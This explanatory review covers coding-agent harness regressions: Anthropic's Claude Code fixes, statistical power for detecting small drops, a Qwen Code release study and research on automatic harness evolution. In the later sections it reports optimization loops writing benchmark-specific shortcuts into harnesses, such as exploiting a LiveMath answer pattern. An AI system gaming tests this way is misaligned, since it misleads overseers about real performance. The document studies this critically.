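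A small check like Mullen and Gunderman's might have caught the bug sooner. It would resume a session after a simulated idle hour, run three more turns, and check that the last prompt still contained the reasoning from the first of those turns. This needs no benchmark and hardly any repetition, but someone has to think to test an idle session.

The third change was a response to Opus 4.7, which tends to write more than its predecessor. The extra text helps on hard problems but uses more tokens. Anthropic therefore told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in its final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression, and Anthropic released the instruction with the new model on April 16.

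While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to see what each did, and ran a wider set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

The 3% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or say whether it means percentage points. A drop in one evaluation out of several could be luck, but seeing the same drop with two models makes that less likely. Removing the instruction had little downside beyond some extra words, so Anthropic didn't need strong proof before acting.

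Anthropic had begun investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The changes reached different users on different dates, so their combined effect looked like a vague, general decline. Outsiders also found the causes hard to identify. On the forum Hacker News, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team responded to one user's detailed analysis by explaining that a change it discussed only hid the model's reasoning from the screen. Fortune (2026) describes widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the repairs possible.

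It also announced new release rules. Every change to Claude Code's system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations on each model, and engineers will keep testing the effect of individual lines. Instructions meant for one model will apply only to that model. More staff will use the exact public version. Any change that might reduce intelligence will get a wider set of tests, a waiting period for problems to surface, and a gradual release.

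Anthropic is also giving its automated code reviewer access to more of the company's code. When engineers reran the reviewer on the change that caused the forgetting bug, Opus 4.7 found the fault once it had all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not.

### Why 50 tasks miss a 3-point drop

Suppose a new instruction really lowers an agent's pass rate by 3 points, and the team tests it once on 50 tasks. Each task is worth 2 points, so the expected loss is one and a half tasks. In Liu and Han's data, running an agent again with nothing changed typically flipped 13% of the hard tasks, which would be six or seven of the 50. A 3-point drop with about that many flips means that each task has, on average, an 8% chance of changing from a pass to a fail and a 5% chance of changing from a fail to a pass:

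expected losses = 50 × 0.08 = 4 tasks

expected gains = 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 tasks

standard deviation of the difference ≈ √(4 + 2.5) ≈ 2.5 tasks, or 5 points

The chance variation is larger than the drop. The worse version would tie with the better one or beat it in about 35% of such comparisons, and a paired significance test would detect the drop in only about 3%. Detecting the drop 80% of the time takes about 1,130 trials of each version, by the power calculation used earlier to compare harnesses. That could be 23 runs of the same 50 tasks or, better, three runs of about 380 tasks, which would also cover more kinds of work.

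On Hacker News, a co-author of SWE-bench made a similar criticism of a public test for declines in Claude Code, which appeared to run 50 tasks once a day. The co-author would use 300 tasks and run them five or ten times a day. At the same flip rate, that would be enough to detect a change of about 2 to 3 points from one day to the next. In the same thread, a member of the Claude Code team confirmed that a fault had entered the harness on January 26, 2026, and that the team had rolled it back on January 28. The public test may have been responding to a real fault, but it ran too few trials to establish that.

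A team that tests every day can also add up small shortfalls. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes a tool, agentrial, that does this with CUSUM, which keeps a running total of how far results fall below the expected level. The total can grow large enough to raise an alarm even when no single day's results look unusual.

### Thirty-five releases with one model

Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with a single model, Qwen3-Next-80B, which they ran on their own server. This ruled out changes in the model, which users tend to blame when an agent gets worse. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, for 3,500 trials in total.

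On average, the agent solved 30.5% of the tasks. The rate varied between 23% and 39% across releases, and an early release was among the best. The rate trended slightly upward, but this could easily be chance (a rank correlation of 0.21, p = 0.23). The average number of tokens per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones. Ben Sghaier and colleagues call this nearly double, but the increase is about 70%.

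They attribute the increase to an 8% longer first prompt and 18% more turns per task. Those two changes would add only about 30 to 40% under the earlier formula for total input, so each turn probably also added more text to the history than before.

The study gives good evidence that the agent became more expensive without a large improvement, but a modest improvement is possible. With 35 releases, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to +0.5.

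Its comparisons between individual releases are weaker. Ben Sghaier and colleagues treat those differences as real because the two runs of each release agreed on 87.7% of task results. But at that rate, the results of about six of the 50 tasks changed between runs of the same release. Even after averaging two runs, the difference between two equally good releases has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. Comparing two releases would therefore detect a true difference of 10 points about four times in five, and would usually miss one of 3 or 4 points.

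If all 35 releases were equally good, their scores would typically span about 10 points by chance. They actually spanned 16, which suggests that some releases did differ in quality, but it is hard to tell which.

The clearest regressions were in token use. Version 0.1.5 came out a day after version 0.1.4 and solved the same share of tasks, 26%, but used 52% more tokens. (The paper's discussion gives the increase as 139%, which doesn't match the paper's token counts.) The changes in version 0.1.5 included rewriting the search tools and changing how the harness presents tool output to the model.

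Those changes passed all the project's automated checks, as did every other regression the team examined. Qwen Code has more than 300 automated tests, but none of them runs the agent on representative programming tasks or limits token use. The reason is probably expense, since developers add about 20 changes a day. A check on token use would still be useful, because detecting a 50% increase should take far fewer trials than detecting a 3-point fall in the pass rate.

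Ben Sghaier and colleagues also report that the riskiest parts of the harness to change are context management and the provider layer, which translates between the harness and the model. The pass rate tended to fall when a release's changes to the provider layer leaned more towards adding code than the previous release's changes did. Adding code to context management was associated with higher token use.

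The statistical evidence for this ranking is thin. In each of two analyses, the team ran up to 270 tests, comparing up to nine measures of change in each of ten components with three measures of quality. Chance alone would produce about 13 results below p = 0.05 in 270 tests, and the paper lists five in one analysis and six in the other. The paper describes its p-values as corrected for the number of tests, but they match the uncorrected values.

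Its main example has a similar weakness. After a change to the provider layer in version 0.5.0, the pass rate fell by 7 points, but a shift that large should occur by chance once or twice in 34 successive comparisons. The paper also reports two different pass rates for that version, 32.5% and 27%. Extra care with context management is still sensible because Claude Code's forgetting bug was in that part of the software, but such incidents support this advice more than these correlations do.

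### When a harness gains tools and helpers

A harness can cause a regression simply by growing. Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarnessBench*, built a test of this from office workflows and tasks from Agents' Last Exam. The agent starts with the most commonly needed tools, stored skills or helper agents, and the test adds rarer ones in stages. The model stays the same, and everything an old task needs remains available. At each stage the agent tries the old tasks again, which gives a measure called backward transfer:

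backward transfer = pass rate on old tasks with the final harness − pass rate on the same tasks when they first appeared

The paper reports each drop in pass rate as a percentage of the earlier rate. In its summary table, the largest drops were 5.3% when the harness gained tools, 4.0% when it gained skills and 34.7% when it gained helper agents. The 34.7% drop comes from a setting where the agent passed only about 5% of tasks, so it probably amounts to one or two tasks. The paper's opening figure gives larger drops of 12.1%, 13.8% and 46.4%, which don't match the table.

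Adding tools also helped an agent based on GPT-5 on the office workflows. It passed 26.0% of tasks with only the tools listed for each one and 30.2% with the full catalogue, although it used nearly three times as many tokens with the full catalogue. A team that looks only at the overall score could therefore add tools, see the score rise and not notice that some old tasks now fail. Reporting results for old and new tasks separately avoids this.

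When the main agent could call helper agents, it usually began failing a task it used to pass because it stopped calling a helper it had relied on. Calling irrelevant new helpers was a smaller problem. On the office workflows, its choice of helpers changed by 25% on tasks it began failing and by 13% on tasks it still passed. Some of that gap would appear even if the same agent were rerun unchanged, because a run that happens to take a different path is more likely to end differently.

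### A repair procedure

These cases suggest an order of work for a team that suspects a regression:

1. Reproduce the failure. Use the version that users have, and recreate their conditions, such as a session left idle for an hour. A fault that appears in 30% of trials takes nine attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

2. Pin the versions. Record the harness version, model, reasoning effort, system prompt and any experiments running on the servers, and turn off automatic updates. If an older harness now fails in the same way, look at the model and its servers. In August 2025, a faulty update to the software that runs Anthropic's models reduced the quality of some Claude Opus 4.1 responses for 56.5 hours, as Willison (2025) reports.

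3. Bisect the releases. Test the one halfway between the last good release and the first bad one, and keep halving the range. Six comparisons are enough to find the first bad release among 35. But if each verdict has a 90% chance of being right, all six will be right only 53% of the time, so each comparison needs enough trials. It helps to test for the specific failure, or for a jump in tokens, instead of a small change in the total score.

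4. Ablate the guilty release. Undo its changes one at a time, down to single lines of the system prompt. Then try undoing them in combination, because Anthropic found that its word limits did their damage together with other prompt changes.

5. Revert or fix. Reverting is usually faster and safer if users can do without the change for a while. A fix makes sense when the cause is clear and the change is worth keeping. Some teams let a model propose the fix, which adds a risk of fitting the harness to its tests.

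6. Rerun the tests on the broken and the repaired versions side by side. Tasks chosen because they failed will often pass on a second attempt with no repair at all, as Liu and Han's retries in OpenCode showed.

7. Add the failure to the regression suite, in the smallest form that still shows it. Confirm that the new test fails on the broken version and passes on the repaired one.

8. Release gradually, to staff first and then to a small share of users. Wait long enough for slow faults to appear, and compare errors, cost and complaints with those of users who still have the old version.

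Bisecting assumes a single fault, but in early April two of Claude Code's three changes were active at once, so undoing either one would have left some users still complaining. Sorting user reports by symptom, model and start date before bisecting makes it easier to treat such faults separately.

Some failures are hard to reproduce because the model's replies vary or an outside service has changed. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a system that records every model and tool call in a failed trial and can replay them exactly. An engineer can run new code at one point in the trial and use the recording for the rest. In a test on six recorded failures, this method flagged the faulty code every time and accepted the corrected version. The method suits faults in the code around the model, such as a missing check before a refund. But if the model's replies come from the recording, the test can't show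 how the model would respond to a new prompt.

The release checks also need testing. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes planting known faults in a system that handles support tickets, using 60 samples from each of two sets of tickets. Removing key safety rules from the prompt cut the share of responses that followed policy by 97 percentage points on one set and 93 on the other, and the checks blocked the release. They also blocked a milder fault that, on one set, lowered routing accuracy by 1 point and policy compliance by 2. On 60 samples, 2 points is about one ticket, so checks that strict would probably block many harmless releases too. An easy way to find out is to run the same version through the checks twice, treating the second copy as a new release.

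## Can a harness be improved automatically without overfitting its tests?

If a test can measure how good a harness is, a program can use that test to improve the harness automatically. Researchers call this harness evolution. In each round, the agent attempts a group of tasks called the search set. A second model, the proposer, reads transcripts of the failures and edits the prompt, the tools or the control code, while the agent's own model stays the same. The agent then attempts the tasks again, and the program keeps the edit only if the score rises.

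*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful edit of this kind. One Terminal-Bench task asks for a program that renders an image. In both trials, the agent made a correct image, checked it, and then deleted it while tidying up. The proposer changed the shell tool to block commands that would delete files that had already passed a final check, and the agent then passed both trials.

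That rule could help with many tasks, but the same loop can also produce rules that help only with the tasks in the search set, which is called overfitting. The usual way to detect overfitting is to withhold some tasks from both the proposer and the program that chooses between versions.

### Three search systems

The survey *Code as Agent Harness* cites an early system called AutoHarness. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, built it at Google DeepMind for text games. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, and Lin and colleagues search over more of the harness:

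| | AutoHarness | Meta-Harness | Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it may edit | Code that proposes moves and rejects illegal ones | A Python program that controls prompts, retrieval, memory and model calls | System prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, code that runs between steps, skills, subagents, long-term memory |
| Feedback | Illegal moves, error messages and sometimes the game's reward | Code, scores and transcripts of every earlier version | A report on each task, with the transcripts available |
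| Search | A tree of versions, balancing promising ones against less explored ones | The proposer can build on any earlier version, and a typical run tests about 60 | Ten rounds of edits to one harness, undoing those that don't work as predicted |

AutoHarness writes separate code for each game. On new plays of the same 145 games, every move was legal. With this code, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 56.3% of its two-player matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%. Overfitting is a small risk here because a game's rules don't change between matches. The results don't show how the code would perform in a game it wasn't written for.

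Lee and colleagues held out tasks in two of their three experiments. In text classification, the harness they selected scored 48.6% on the held-out tests, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the best earlier harness. On nine datasets not used in the search, it averaged 73.1%, while ACE averaged 70.2%. In mathematics, the search produced a method for retrieving solved problems as examples. On 200 new problems, this method raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, but beat a standard keyword search by only 1.3 points. The paper describes all five models as held out, although the team had used one of them to select the harness.

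The third experiment used the same 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2 for both the search and the final score. Lee and colleagues argue that splitting the tasks would have left too few to guide the search. They checked the code for material copied from particular tasks, which can catch a stored answer but may miss a general-looking rule that suits only this benchmark. With Claude Opus 4.6, their harness scored 76.4%, against 74.7% for one of the hand-built harnesses the search started from, a difference of one or two tasks.

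### The rise from 69.7% to 77.0%

In the best-known result in this field, Lin and colleagues' AHE started from a harness with only a shell tool and raised GPT-5.4's pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0% over ten rounds of edits. The model and its reasoning effort stayed the same. Each task was tried twice, so the gain was 13 more successes in 178 trials.

Lin and colleagues did not hold out any tasks. The proposer read reports on all 89, and the final score is the highest any version reached on those same tasks. The score fell from 75.8% to 73.0% before reaching 77.0% in the eighth round.

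On SWE-bench Verified, the finished harness solved 75.6% of tasks and the original solved 75.2%. That difference is two tasks in 500, well within chance, although the finished harness used 12% fewer tokens. In further tests on Terminal-Bench 2, with three models from other developers and GPT-5.4 at two other effort settings, it gained between 2.3 and 10.1 points.

The evidence is too weak to establish Lin and colleagues' conclusion that the harness captured general engineering experience. All five tests with other models showed gains, averaging 5.2 points, which suggests that the original gain was more than luck. But those tests used the same tasks that had shaped the harness, and the only test on different tasks found almost no change in the pass rate.

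### Why the best of many variants looks too good

Suppose a program tests 20 variants of a harness that are all equally good. Each score has a standard error of 3 points, meaning that it typically misses the true pass rate by about that much. Some variants will be lucky, and the program will pick the luckiest. The highest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard errors too high:

1.87 × 3 ≈ 5.6 points

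The program would report a gain of 5.6 points when there was none. Testing more variants increases this false gain, because the multiplier rises from 1.54 for 10 variants to about 2.3 for 60.

Searching can still be worthwhile when the variants really differ. Suppose their true pass rates have a standard deviation of 2 points. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(2² + 3²), or 3.6 points, and the winner looks about 6.7 points better than average. The share of that lead that is real is:

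2² / (2² + 3²) ≈ 0.31

On average, the winner is therefore about 2.1 points better than the typical variant. Running four times as many trials of each variant would halve the standard error and raise the real gain to about 3.0 points, while the apparent gain would fall to 4.7.

Choosing the version with the best score could explain part of AHE's reported gain. If reruns changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, as they did for Liu and Han's hard tasks, each AHE score would have a standard error of about 1.9 points. The best score among ten equally good versions would then be about 2.9 points too high, which is 40% of the reported gain.

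Some searches barely improve on the harness they start with. In *HELIX* (2026), only two of 64 new harnesses beat the original, and 23 solved no tasks. The best new harness solved 52 tasks and the original solved 50. With that many candidates, a two-task lead could easily be luck.

Rerunning the winner on the same tasks removes the luck of selection, because the new score wasn't picked for being high. But it doesn't remove overfitting, since a rule written for those tasks will help on every rerun. In an example from *Bad Genius* (2026), Meta-Harness tried nine candidates on 30 questions and chose one that scored 84.4%, against 81.1% for the original harness. On separate questions, the chosen harness scored 9.8 points below the original. If luck were the only problem, the two harnesses should have scored about the same, so this search probably made the harness worse.

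*BOXBOX* (2026) found a similar loss on tasks that involve making programs faster. An evolved harness sped programs up by an average of 1.28 times on the test tasks, compared with 1.44 times for the harness it started from. Both papers used these searches as baselines for their own methods, so the researchers had less reason to tune the searches well.

### A test with held-out tasks

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reran AHE on Terminal-Bench 2.1, using 45 tasks for the search, another 10 to choose which version to keep, and the remaining 34 for the final test. On those 34, the new harness scored 1.2 points higher with Claude Opus 4.6, the same with GPT-5.4 and 1.4 points lower with GPT-5.4 mini, an average change of about zero.

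This is the most direct check of AHE's approach, but it isn't an exact repeat, because Wang and colleagues used a smaller search budget, with one trial per task instead of two, and turned off a part of AHE that searches public sources for ideas. The test is also small enough that, at a 13% flip rate, the average change has a margin of error of about 5 points, so a modest improvement is still possible.

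They also asked whether the computing would be better spent on extra attempts at each task. When the agents had no access to the tests, five rounds of evolution gave an average score of 67.4%, slightly below the original harness's 68.2%. Trying each task five times and letting the model choose its best attempt gave 72.3%. Improving the harness could still be a better use of computing over time, because a team runs the search once but has to run extra attempts on every new task. But that is true only if the improvement carries over to new tasks, and in this experiment it didn't.

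### Shortcuts that held-out tasks miss

Held-out tasks can share a flaw with the search set. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a flaw in LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions. In 21 of the 35 search questions, test-takers could answer that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proven. This was the right answer every time. Meta-Harness, AHE and a third system, SkillOpt, found this pattern and wrote it into their harnesses.

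The held-out questions had the same pattern. With one small model, the harness from Meta-Harness correctly answered all 53 questions that contained this option, but only 22 of the other 71. Its overall accuracy of 60% would look like a success to anyone who hadn't read the harness.

Ding and colleagues therefore split each gain into three parts:

total gain = overfitting + extra computing + remainder

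The researchers measured overfitting by removing the shortcuts they found and recording how far the score fell. They measured the effect of extra computing by giving the original harness as much computing as the new one used. The rest of the gain is the most that could come from a generally better harness. Across 21 significant gains, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computing for 14%.

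These averages depend heavily on LiveMath and on ALFWorld, a simulated household with very regular tasks. In ALFWorld, some harnesses completed the tasks with fixed rules and never called the model. On SWE-bench Verified, the team found shortcuts in only one of five significant gains. But even a large remainder doesn't guarantee that a harness will do better on new tasks. In two of the five, the team found neither shortcuts nor extra computing, yet the new harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

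Outside ALFWorld, gains shrank on the held-out tasks in 13 of 15 settings, and in 8 they shrank by more than half. Using a separate validation set to choose the version helped in 10 of 16 settings and hurt in 6. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) found that validation scores are also too optimistic. In 115 of 162 searches, the final harness's test score was lower than the best validation score during the search. Harder test tasks could explain part of that gap, but a search that uses the same validation tasks every round can also gradually overfit them. The final test therefore needs a third set of tasks, separate from those used to improve the harness and to choose the version.

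### Regression checks before accepting an edit

A search can also break things that used to work. AHE's proposer has to predict which tasks each edit will fix and which it might break. Over nine rounds, it predicted only 5 of 45 regressions, although some of the 45 were probably due to chance, since each task had just two trials.

One safeguard is to accept an edit only if it passes a regression suite. *Self-Harness* (2026) does this and reports higher pass rates on held-out tasks for all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) similarly adds 20 previously solved tasks to every 40 new ones when the search moves to a new benchmark.

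*AutoSaddler* (2026) tested the effect of removing a related safeguard, checks on a separate set of development tasks. The share of previously solved tasks that failed fell by 0.24 points per round with the checks and rose by 0.16 points without them. The version without checks also lacked a step in which the proposer reflects on its edits, so the checks may not explain the whole difference.

Unrelated tasks can hide the effect of an edit, so a larger suite is not always the best use of trials. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026) proposes a method that focuses its checks on the behavior an edit is meant to change. On held-out tasks, the method came first or tied for first in 8 of 12 comparisons, with one twenty-fourth of Self-Harness's testing budget.

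### LangChain's recipe

LangChain, a company that sells tools for building and monitoring agents, combines several of these safeguards. Trivedy, in *Better Harness*, describes its recipe:

1. Collect test cases from staff, records of real use and public datasets, and label each with the behavior it tests.
2. Divide each category into optimization tasks and held-out tasks.
3. Measure the current harness on both.
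4. Read the transcripts, make one targeted change and retest, looking for regressions as well as gains.
5. Have a person review the changes, partly to remove instructions that only fit the optimization tasks.

Trivedy automatically optimized a harness on five tasks and tested it on 14 held-out tasks. Held-out successes rose from 9 to 13 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 7 to 13 with GLM-5. Nearly all of the improvement was in asking users better follow-up questions, where Sonnet 4.6 rose from 2 successes out of 6 to 6, and GLM-5 from 1 to 6. One of the new instructions told the agent not to ask for details the user had already given.

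Both models improved similarly, so the gains are unlikely to be luck, even though Trivedy reports no repeated runs. But the held-out tasks test the same two behaviors as the optimization tasks, so the result shows that the loop can correct a known habit, not that it makes an agent better in general. LangChain also has a commercial interest in the method, which depends on the kind of transcripts its products collect.

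### Which gains survive

The gains that hold up best on separate tasks often come from correcting a frequent, specific failure. *HarnessBank* (2026) searched for better harnesses with Qwen3.6-27B in seven kinds of work, then tested them on separate tasks with three attempts at each. Six of the harnesses gained between 9 and 15.4 points, and chance would not easily explain any of these gains. The most common improvement was recovery from turns in which the model reasoned too long and returned nothing. Liu and Han suspected a similar problem behind OpenCode's poor results with another Qwen model. The seventh harness, for SWE-bench, gained 13.9 points on the search tasks but only 5.1 on the 26 test tasks, which were too few to rule out chance.

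There is much less evidence of a lasting gain for strong models on established coding benchmarks. Wang and colleagues found no average improvement on held-out terminal tasks, and Lin and colleagues' harness solved only two more tasks on SWE-bench Verified. When Ding and colleagues ran AHE on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Opus 4.8, the score did not rise even on the search set.

Automatic improvement is more promising in long games. Wang and colleagues let agents revise their own harnesses while playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the player has to discover. Opus 4.8 averaged 77.5 when it could revise its harness, and 43.3 with a fixed harness and the same number of actions. The agent adapted each harness to the game it was playing, so this shows that an agent can learn during a long task, but not that the harness would help elsewhere.

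Most studies report a single search for each setting, so they don't show whether a second search would do as well. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) repeated the search three times on each of three benchmarks, and the gains varied in size. The average gain also shrank as the agents got more attempts per task. This suggests that the new harnesses mainly made agents more reliable at tasks they could already solve sometimes, which would still help a user who gets only one attempt.

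None of these studies reports an A/B test with real users. An automatic search tries many edits and keeps those that raise an offline score, so it would be especially likely to select edits that raise the score without giving users what they want.
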